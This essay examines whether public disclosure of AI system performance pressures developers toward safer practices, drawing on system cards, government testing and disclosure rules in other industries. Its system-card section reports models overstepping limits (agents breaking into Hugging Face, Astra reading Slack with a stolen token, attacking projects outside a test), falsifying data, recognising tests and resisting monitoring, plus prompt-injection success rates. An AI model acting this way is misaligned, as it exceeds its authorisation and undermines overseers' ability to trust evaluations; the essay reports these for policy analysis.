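# Public disclosure of AI system performance as pressure for safer company practices, and its limits

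## What is disclosed about AI systems, by whom and to whom

In AI policy, disclosure means making information about an AI system or its developer available to people outside the company. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release, such as OpenAI, which makes the models behind ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A common argument for disclosure is that once outsiders can see what a system is and how it performs, its developer comes under pressure to improve its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who may use it. Some people see disclosure as the best first step in governing AI, while others see it as a substitute for stronger rules.

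The argument mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and California at 10^26 (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

### What there is to disclose

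The most basic information about a system is the data and computing power behind it and the uses its developer has in mind. Frontier developers tend to be vague about these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which would probably fit most large models of the period. The article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as undisclosed.

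Developers publish much more about how a system performs. The evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer, while a safety evaluation might test whether it refuses a stranger's request to do so. Readers need to know which kind of evaluation a score comes from, because a high score on the break-in test would appeal to a security firm but worry nearly everyone else.

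A developer can also disclose what it does about risk, usually in a safety framework. This is a published plan for how the company will assess severe risks and what it will do at stated levels of risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's framework required safeguards on that model even while only staff were using it. A framework is mostly a set of promises, so its value to outsiders depends on whether they also learn what the company later did.

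Incident reports, the last kind of disclosure, describe harm or failures that could have caused it, and are either published or sent to an authority. OpenAI published one after its agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. Anthropic's similar threat intelligence reports describe misuse by customers. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) highlights cases from the September issue, including a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. No evaluation would have found that system, because it depended on what a particular customer chose to build.

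Much of this material appears in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations, risks and safeguards. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, introduced the "model card" in 2019 to state a model's intended use, its performance across groups of people and its known limitations. Developers later expanded the format to cover the whole system around the model, and they now use "model card" and "system card" for much the same document, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

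### Who discloses, and who gets to read it

The developer is the main source of information about its own systems, and it chooses the timing and wording. It also often publishes other people's findings. Third-party assessment is testing or review by people the developer does not employ, such as the frontier-model testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Their results may appear in their own reports or as a few paragraphs in the developer's card. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI announced late in 2026 that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

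Some information comes out without the developer's consent. Hugging Face made the July break-in public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. A victim has little reason to wait for the responsible company to finish its review. Information also leaks, about testers as well as developers. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the White House had asked the main US testing centre to report informally to one of its offices.

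Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that the recipients of disclosures need different information because they make different decisions. Investors want to know about risks to the company's finances, while human rights groups want to know who is harmed. A table of benchmark scores might help a customer choose a model, but Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that it means much to an investor or a policymaker.

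Companies also restrict some information to a narrower readership. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that a company uses in-house, often to speed up its own AI research, where outsiders see very little. It proposes disclosing the models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weighs the risks of disclosure in each category. The framework applies to both public system cards and the private periodic reports that regulators receive under newer laws. Some details are reported privately because a detailed description of a safeguard also helps anyone who wants to get past it. A regulator, or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, can read material that would be reckless to post online. Anthropic's system card, for instance, links to a redacted version of the company's August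 2026 risk report.

### Openness, explanation and verification

People use "transparency" for several things that disclosure does not include, such as releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, but they may learn very little about how it was made or what its makers found when they tested it. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had some kind of model card. Safety-specific fields appeared for 376 models, often with generic warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" and no account of any test. More popular models did not have fuller documentation. It is also common for a company to document a model in detail but withhold its weights, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1,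 which has a card of more than 200 pages. Open weights do have one advantage for public pressure on companies, which is that outsiders can run their own tests without asking permission.

Other disclosures explain a system's decisions or inner workings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents that help people interpret an explanation of an individual decision, including the explanation's limits. Somebody would want such a document if an automated system had turned down their loan application. Researchers also try to explain a model's inner workings more generally, and Anthropic includes some analyses of this sort in its card. But a company can report how often a model fails without knowing why, and for many purposes the failure rate is what outsiders need.

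The most important distinction for the rest of the argument is between published claims and checked ones. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) observed that social media platforms rarely gave third parties enough access to validate the figures in their transparency reports, and could choose to report only what suited them. Much of what AI developers publish raises a similar problem. Anthropic, for example, states that it ran most of the evaluations in its card in-house. Those results may be correct, but most readers have to take them on trust.

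### One system card, part by part

The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, is a reasonable example, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It opens with a safety overview, whose main point is that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Most of the other points compare Astra favourably with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One exception is that OpenAI reports Astra's written reasoning now reveals less about misbehaviour to anyone monitoring it. A journalist or legislator who read only these pages would learn the main claims, good and bad.

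The part on data and training is a few short paragraphs that name no datasets and give no figure for computing power, so it is of almost no use to a reader. The part on internal deployment is more useful. OpenAI lists encryption of the model files, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. These are specific enough that a regulator or a former employee could say whether the company kept to them. Most of them are safety measures in Charnock and colleagues' terms, and that part of the card has little on usage, such as how many staff run Astra and for what.

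OpenAI next reports tests of whether the model responds safely to difficult requests, including requests from users under 18. It built the main test set from cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran it without the extra protections that surround the model in its products. The scores therefore do not measure how often ChatGPT gives a harmful answer. OpenAI also warns against comparing them with scores in its earlier cards. Readers can still compare Astra with Sol on the same questions, and Astra generally did better.

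The robustness part covers deliberate attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading it will follow them. On OpenAI's own injection tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks, allowed 15 tries per scenario, and estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Gray Swan's estimate is probably more relevant to a firm giving Astra access to its email, because real attackers can try more than once.

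OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, against 60.5 for Sol. HealthBench is public, so an outsider with access to Astra could attempt the same measurement. Such a check has some value because OpenAI misconfigured its original runs and corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September, a change it recorded in a log at the top of the card. Outsiders cannot repeat the card's measurement of factual errors, because it draws on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged, and only OpenAI holds those.

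The alignment section covers whether the model stays within what people have authorised it to do. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one of the examples OpenAI published, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A security manager can respond by restricting which credentials an agent can access.

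OpenAI also includes less reassuring findings from outside evaluators here. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises and found that it attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol (in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100), but declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

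Readers can learn little from a single card about how companies compare. Anthropic organises its card differently, and adds an assessment of the model's welfare. Outsiders have started to compare the cards and look for contradictions. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards so that readers can compare models and spot what is missing. In November 2026 thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to Anthropic's judgement that its new model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic's benchmark in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 was a sustained doubling, and METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, possibly as much as 3. Nobody could have raised this objection from Anthropic's card alone, but it isn't conclusive, because METR's estimate concerned a related internal model.

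### A result that only a government sees

If a developer gives its model to a government institute and neither publishes what the institute finds, the findings still count as disclosed under the definition above, because people outside the company have them. But this kind of disclosure works very differently from a published system card.

In June 2026, a US executive order asked developers to give the federal government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing framework is confidential, and that neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release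 Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The government's testing centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. The public can therefore read the British institute's findings on Astra but not those of the American reviewers.

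Unpublished results can still put pressure on companies in private. AISI has no power to approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, but it shares its findings with developers, who can then strengthen safeguards before release. A company may be more open with a tester who won't embarrass it. Officials who have seen a bad result can prepare the government's own defences and might push for a stricter law or refuse to buy the product. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a case for some secrecy because an early look at a model could be strategically valuable for offensive and defensive cyber work, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

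Everybody else can put pressure on a company only if the findings are published. Customers can't switch to a safer product because of a finding they have never heard of, and investors, reporters and voters can't act on it either. Nor can they infer anything from a company's silence, because it may have passed, failed or never taken part. Secrecy also protects the tester from scrutiny. Critics told the Associated Press that the US centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry, and outsiders can't show whether that has happened without the reports.

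Private pressure also depends on the developer taking part. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not give AISI access to their new models, and that Anthropic was declining for the second time in a month. That refusal at least became news in Britain, whereas under the American framework a developer could skip the review without anyone having to disclose it.

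## The argument that disclosure makes companies safer, step by step

The argument that disclosure makes companies safer is much older than AI. After the 1929 stock market crash left millions of Americans with worthless shares, President Franklin Roosevelt backed laws requiring publicly traded companies to publish standardised accounts. He echoed the jurist Louis Brandeis, who had called sunlight the best disinfectant. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) compares those laws with later American rules on nutrition labels, toxic pollution, mortgage lending and medical errors. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung observe that governments increasingly use such rules when direct regulation, taxes or subsidies are impractical. By their count, as reported in The American Prospect, the US federal government adopted 133 such rules from 1996 to 2005.

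Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this approach targeted transparency. A government makes organisations publish specific facts to influence specific choices, such as which car to buy. Such a policy has a stated purpose, a defined set of organisations that must report, a defined scope of information, a standard format and place of publication, and some means of enforcement. A company knows what it has to do under an ordinary safety standard, but under targeted transparency it has to work out from the behaviour of customers, investors and others whether it is doing well enough. The policy does not require those people to use the information or the company to respond to them.

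### Five premises and a conclusion

Applied to an AI developer, the argument runs as follows:

1. The company discloses how its system performs and what it does about risk.
2. The information is accurate, and outsiders can compare it with what other companies publish.
3. Some audience notices the information and understands it.
4. That audience can reward or punish the company.
5. Better protection is the company's cheapest response.

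Therefore, the company improves its protections.

Fung and colleagues describe much the same sequence as an "action cycle". A company publishes information, users change what they do in response, and the company notices and adjusts. For the argument to work, the company must be able to make more money or avoid more trouble by being safer, but it doesn't have to care about safety.

A law can secure the first premise by requiring companies to publish even when they have good commercial reasons to stay silent. Making the results comparable is harder. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, pointed out in 2025 that AI companies use different technical methods to assess the same capability or risk. So even if each result is accurate, a customer can't use them to choose between two models.

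Whether people use disclosed information depends largely on how well it fits into decisions they already make. Fung and colleagues find that people need to see the information as valuable, get it when and where they are choosing, and understand it without much effort. Los Angeles County requires restaurants to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window, where customers can easily see it as they decide whether to eat there. A 200-page system card is far less convenient, although a bank's security team that is about to buy access to a model might well read the relevant part.

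An audience also needs some power over the company. Employers in the US have to tell workers about hazardous chemicals, but many workers can neither change jobs easily nor persuade a manager to use a different chemical. A polluting factory may respond to bad publicity, but it loses nothing when a worried family moves away.

The premise about the cheapest response is easy to overlook. Some American factories reported lower emissions after changing how they estimated them, without actually polluting less. Even an honest response can fail to achieve a policy's goal. Fung and colleagues give the example of shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. They would say the policy has effects but is not effective, because the labels change what people buy without reducing heart disease.

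### An invented example

Suppose a developer can spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that would cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 4% to 2%. An incident would cost the company $500 million and other people $3 billion.

If nobody outside the company can see whether it has the safeguard, the company benefits only by reducing its own expected losses. That reduction is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year. The safeguard costs twice that, so the company doesn't build it. The expected saving for society as a whole would be 2% of $3.5 billion, or $70 million a year, but most of that would go to people outside the company.

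Now suppose the company has to publish test results that show whether it has built the safeguard. Customers who could go elsewhere bring in $2 billion of its yearly profit. Without disclosure, the safeguard costs $10 million more than it is worth to the company. That is 0.5% of the $2 billion, so the company will build the safeguard once it expects poor results to cost it more than 0.5% of that profit.

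To estimate the loss, the company can multiply three shares together: the customers who read the results, the readers who understand them, and those among them who switch. (The shares are weighted by profit, so a few large business accounts could make up most of the readers.) If 5% read, half of those understand and 40% of those switch, then

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01,

and the company would lose 1% of the profit, or $20 million. The safeguard is now worth $30 million a year to the company, and it goes ahead. If only 2% read, the loss is 0.4%, or $8 million. The safeguard is then worth $18 million, and the company leaves it out.

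With the other shares fixed, the company acts if more than 2.5% of customers read the results, so it would still act if 97% ignored them. But the successful case is fragile, because halving any one of its shares cuts the loss to 0.5%, where the company is indifferent.

The company acts on its forecast of these shares, which could easily be wrong. Fung and colleagues note that managers often make improvements before the public demands them, to protect their market share or reputation. Nervous managers might therefore build the safeguard even if hardly anyone would have read the results. Managers can also misread how customers respond to disclosure. A food company might blame falling sales of a sugary cereal on a competitor's advertising when shoppers were reacting to the label.

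Even when better protection is more profitable than accepting poor results, another response may be cheaper. In the case where 5% read, building the safeguard leaves the company $10 million a year better off than accepting the poor results. Suppose the company could instead tune the model to do well on the published tests, without changing the chance of an incident. This would keep the $20 million of profit from customers, so it would be more profitable than the safeguard if it cost less than $10 million a year.

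### Who can put pressure on a company

Customers are the audience that most people have in mind. They need to know how products compare on the risks that affect them, and they can buy from someone else. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) uses a standard economic model of a "market for lemons", in which sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't. If a share λ of the products are bad, a buyer with no other information will pay at most the average value,

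(1 − λ)u_H + λu_L,

where u_H is the value of a good product and u_L the value of a bad one. Say that a good product is worth $100 to the buyer, a bad one is worth $40, and half are bad. Buyers will pay at most $70, so a company whose careful product costs $80 to make can't sell it at a profit. With full disclosure, buyers would pay up to $100 for the good product, and competition would push the price of the bad one down to its cost. The paper concentrates on buyers, so it helps to explain why careful companies might want disclosure but says less about whether careless ones would improve.

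Business customers probably matter more here than people who chat with a model at home. CDT notes that firms that deploy models have interests and obligations that make them sensitive to those models' risks. They also have options besides switching providers. In the formal model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), they can pay the provider for more safety training or do the training themselves on their private data. The paper assumes that the provider suffers no direct loss of reputation and has no liability for accidents, so its only incentives to invest in safety come from its dealings with these firms. If a firm does the training itself, the provider may feel little pressure. Customers can also make providers less cautious, for example by leaving a model that refuses borderline requests for one that refuses fewer.

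Investors want to know how likely a failure is and what it would do to future profits. They can sell their shares, ask for a higher return, or use whatever votes they have. According to Fung and colleagues, executives of public companies pay close attention to investors because the share price affects both the cost of raising money and their own pay. But an investor has no direct reason to care about a harm that never affects the company's finances.

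Insurers need similar information and can respond by adjusting the premium or refusing cover. Suppose the developer in the example insures against its $500 million loss. An insurer who can't see the safeguard has to charge the same premium with or without it, so the company would save nothing by building it. If the insurer can see the safeguard, a premium equal to the expected loss falls from $20 million to $10 million. Disclosure therefore restores the incentive the company had before it bought insurance. But the saving is still only half the safeguard's cost, so the rest of the incentive has to come from some other audience.

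Employees usually know a lot about their own team's work, but they may know less about the rest of the company or how a rival handles the same risk. Published information lets them compare the company's practice with its promises. They can then object internally, leave, turn down a job offer or report misconduct. AI researchers with several offers can presumably do these things more easily than most workers. Reporting misconduct is still risky for them, partly because whistleblower laws often protect only people who report violations of the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported the breach might not be protected.

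The press and the public work mainly through politics and reputation. They need findings simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and they usually depend on intermediaries to produce them. Few Americans looking for a mortgage consult the data that banks publish on their lending by race and income, but community groups analysed it and used it to press banks to lend more to disadvantaged customers. Banks were most responsive when they wanted to merge, because regulators then reviewed their record of lending to local communities. In AI, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) plays a similar role by scoring major developers on how much they disclose. It is intended to influence companies as well as measure them. However, a company can raise its score by publishing more, whatever the publications reveal about its safeguards.

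Regulators need more detail, and they can investigate, fine companies or write new rules. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency helps governments check the AI they buy, judge whether developers' existing practices make further policy necessary, and direct limited enforcement resources to the right companies. A government that buys AI is also a customer, and it may be one that a developer would not want to lose.

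A court can order a company to pay for harm, but it needs evidence of what the company knew and how it responded. A published safety framework could give the injured party a specific commitment to point to. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that careful developers might also reduce their exposure to lawsuits by showing that they met verified, industry-wide standards.

Companies can match a competitor's safety practices, or advertise better ones, only if they know what those practices are and what the competitor gains from them. Bommasani and colleagues expect published and independently verified safety measures to produce a "race to the top", because anyone could see which company had fallen behind. This seems plausible if customers or regulators penalise companies that fall behind. If they don't, a cautious company could conclude from the same information that it can do less without being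 penalised. Charnock and colleagues, in their proposal on internal models, acknowledge that developers may do no more than a disclosure standard requires. They also accept that openness about how companies use AI to speed up their research could intensify the race between them, although they consider this risk minimal given the better oversight that openness would allow.

Finally, managers can respond to their own company's figures even if nobody outside the company reads them. When US law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some said that signing made them focus on the total for the first time. Managers who already wanted a change could also use the new requirement to argue for it. Frontier developers may learn less this way because they run many of the tests anyway, and Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the relevant information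 for internal use. A disclosure requirement could matter more for tests that a company would otherwise skip. CDT argues that developers will be more reluctant to skip an important test to rush out a model if they have to admit it publicly.

These pressures can add up. In the example where 2% of customers read the results, the company was only $2 million a year short of having a financial reason to build the safeguard. The risk of losing a government contract or having to pay more to recruit researchers could easily make up the difference.

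### How people have applied the argument to AI

Graham, a co-author of *Full Disclosure*, wrote *Disclosure Dilemmas* after seven leading AI companies made voluntary transparency commitments to the White House in July 2023. She describes the theory behind earlier disclosure rules as the idea that standardised, comparable information will inform consumers' choices and lead companies to make safer products, which might now include AI. But she warns that companies may publish information that people can't use or understand, consumers may lack the time or any real alternative, and companies may be unable or unwilling to reduce the risk even when consumers do switch. Her objections apply to nearly every step of the argument, but she still considers disclosure a reasonable place to start.

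*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes a broader version of the argument, with less emphasis on consumers. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues recommend publishing information about how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, the tests they run before release, and how people use the models after release. In many cases they favour disclosure to the general public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm. But they say transparency is often not enough by itself to hold companies accountable. They want outsiders to be able to check companies' claims, and point out that a developer can't disclose risks it doesn't know about.

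Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", where companies disclose more and nothing else improves. Bommasani and colleagues respond in the report that publication allows governments, media, civil society and academics to hold companies to account together, and that a concrete plan for using the information would help. This is reasonable, but it assumes that these groups have the time, expertise and power to act, which is much of what the critics doubt.

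Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes legislation that Anthropic itself would have to comply with. The law would apply only to the largest developers, with example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. These companies would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. This would partly solve the whistleblower problem, since an employee who exposed the lie would be reporting a violation of the law. Anthropic expects these requirements to help the public and policymakers distinguish responsible from irresponsible practices.

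Anthropic has an interest in this version of the argument. By its own account, the required framework resembles its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law would require little new from Anthropic and possibly more from a less prepared competitor. Anthropic also opposes rigid government standards, which could burden it much more than disclosure. But the law would also take away Anthropic's freedom to stop publishing, and Anthropic presents this as one of the law's purposes. The proposal could still be good, but Anthropic's support isn't strong evidence that disclosure would put much pressure on Anthropic.

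The proposal has most of the features that Fung and colleagues identify in targeted transparency policies, including defined targets, a place of publication and enforcement. It mainly lacks standardisation. Fung and colleagues expect a policy to specify how companies measure what they report, whereas Anthropic wants standards to begin as light and flexible requirements because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That concern is fair, but two companies could both comply fully and leave readers unable to tell whose model was safer. A regulator could still check whether each company followed its own framework, so the proposal seems better suited to catching broken promises than to helping customers choose.

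Some supporters of disclosure give reasons that don't depend on punishing companies. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that outside experts can find mistakes in a well-meaning company's tests. Its example is an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, a problem OpenAI's own testing missed. It also argues that biosecurity experts and officials need to hear about a dangerous capability immediately so that they can prepare defences, which would be useful even if the developer changed nothing. Both benefits require accurate information and readers competent to use it, but neither depends on the company losing customers. Transformer quotes Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, two AI governance researchers, who hold that deliberate regulation is impossible if the public and many experts don't know what companies are building.

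Transformer, Anthropic and CDT differ over how much disclosure can do by itself. Transformer calls it the only viable check on companies when there are no binding rules. Anthropic calls it a practical first step that could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. CDT also supports disclosure, but warns that vague demands for transparency can use up political will and regulatory capacity that more careful proposals need. CDT wants each requirement to come with a clear explanation of how the information would lead to change.

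Time may be the hardest constraint on this approach. Graham warns that disclosure rules can take years or decades to produce safer products, and that they need repeated revision as companies learn to game them. She cites American financial reporting as a system that did improve, mostly after successive crises. Fung and colleagues add that the US took 40 years to establish an authoritative way of setting accounting standards, in a field that changed far more slowly than AI does. If Anthropic is right that evaluation methods last only months, an AI disclosure rule would have to be revised much more often than financial reporting rules were.

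## What disclosure rules did in other industries

Governments have made restaurants, water utilities, mines, hospitals and factories publish safety information, and economists have tried to measure the effects. This is hard because safety also changes for other reasons. If injuries fall by 10% after a disclosure rule, they might have fallen by 10% anyway. Researchers therefore take the change in the group that the rule covered and subtract the change in a comparison group that it didn't cover. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

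The results are mixed. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reviews earlier work, including nursing home ratings that barely changed where patients went and school grades that affected house prices less and less because the grades were so erratic. Restaurant grading in Los Angeles was for many years the main exception.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

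In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, while a restaurant that scored below 70 had to display its numerical score. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

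Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once restaurants had to post their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year in revenue. The comparison group was restaurants that had not yet had their first graded inspection. Because the county timed inspections at random, this is fairly good evidence that customers cared about the grades.

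Inspection scores rose too, by 5.3% where posting was compulsory and 3.9% in cities where it was still voluntary (in many of which restaurants probably expected it to become compulsory soon). This result is weaker because every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, which left no inspected but ungraded restaurants for comparison, and because the county changed its scoring criteria two months after the grades began. Jin and Leslie tried to separate the effect of the grades from that of the new criteria statistically. They also found a suspicious spike in scores at exactly 90, and thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

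To test whether the grades had made diners safer or inspectors had simply become more lenient, Jin and Leslie examined hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors do not control. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, and estimated that the grades had cut foodborne admissions by about 20%.

This figure became very influential. Ho and colleagues count nearly 30 jurisdictions that have adopted restaurant grading since, and they found that the illness result was cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified. The result also supplied much of the evidence for treating restaurant grades as a model of targeted transparency, as Fung and colleagues do.

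### Whether fewer people fell ill

Ho and colleagues initially believed in restaurant grading and were planning a randomised trial of it in Seattle and King County, with hospital admissions as the outcome. Their calculations showed that admissions vary so much by chance that they would struggle to detect even a 20% fall. Wondering how the original Los Angeles study had detected an effect, they collected hospital data back to 1983, whereas that study's data started in 1995.

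The longer series showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, and its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Infections then dropped across the region as egg producers tightened their practices. In 1998, when Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grades, reported salmonella fell by 19.5% there and by 40.8% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues reran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had also introduced grading that year, and found the same "effect" there.

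They also found a problem in the original equation. The comparison should take the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles minus the change elsewhere, and then subtract the same difference for other digestive disorders. Measured in logarithms, where −0.19 is a fall of roughly 17%, the comparison with the rest of Southern California is

(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

which is close to nothing. Jin and Leslie's equation let the two kinds of illness follow separate trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one trend everywhere else. In this comparison the shared trend is −0.05, a blend of falling foodborne illness and rising digestive disorders, and the calculation becomes

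(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29,

an apparent fall of about a quarter.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal issue that the decline in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and northern California, although it is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. According to Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, they also accepted that the corrected equation gave more trustworthy results. Jin and Leslie suggested that the grades might have made food safer in the surrounding counties as well. Handan-Nader and Ho doubt this, because the region covers over 55,000 square miles and the drop was the same size everywhere within the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of Los Angeles's 20,000 or so restaurants. The outbreak seems to me a much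 better explanation, since a protective effect from the grades would have had to reach San Diego before many Los Angeles restaurants had one.

The grades may still have affected health. Ho and colleagues' corrected estimate for compulsory grading in 1995–1999 is zero, with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. Food Safety Magazine describes a survey in which agencies that graded their inspections reported 61% fewer outbreaks on average than agencies that didn't, but agencies that choose to grade may differ in other ways. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. So there is decent evidence that customers responded to the grades and some evidence that kitchens improved, but little evidence that fewer people fell ill.

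### Reports to water customers

Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to send customers an annual report listing contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities had to mail the report directly to customers, so Bennear and Olmstead could compare them with smaller ones before and after the rule. The larger utilities cut their total violations by 30–44%. They cut severe health violations by 40–57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

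Large and small utilities differ in ways besides their mailing duties, and one state might be unusual. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead therefore repeated the analysis with national data from 1990 to 2001 in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2023), matching similar systems before comparing them. Violations of health standards again fell significantly, and the effect lasted at least four years. Baker and colleagues also checked whether utilities had neglected less visible standards to improve the visible ones, and found no evidence of it. The main remaining weakness is that American utilities generally arrange their own water sampling, so a violation enters the data only if the utility tests properly and reports the result.

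These results are surprising because a household can't switch to another water company. Perhaps customers complained, or managers feared that they would. If the pressure came from organised, well-informed residents, one might expect utilities' responses to vary with their customers' demographic or political characteristics, but Baker and colleagues found no sign of this. Managers may instead have simply disliked mailing out an admission of failure. If so, disclosure can work on a company whose customers can't leave, but the study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

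### Mine owners and workplace inspections

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public elsewhere, so the rule was an unusually clean test of whether it matters where information appears. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file with the SEC.

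Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that, for the 151 owners covered, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the companies were doing something costly and not just filling in forms differently. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reports that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an order to deal with an imminent danger, equivalent to $39 million for a company worth $10 billion.

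The timing weakens the comparison. Congress passed the law a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people. The mine belonged to a large listed company, and the explosion may have made other listed companies more careful, regardless of what they had to report. The market reaction helps address this problem because it shows investors responding to particular disclosures.

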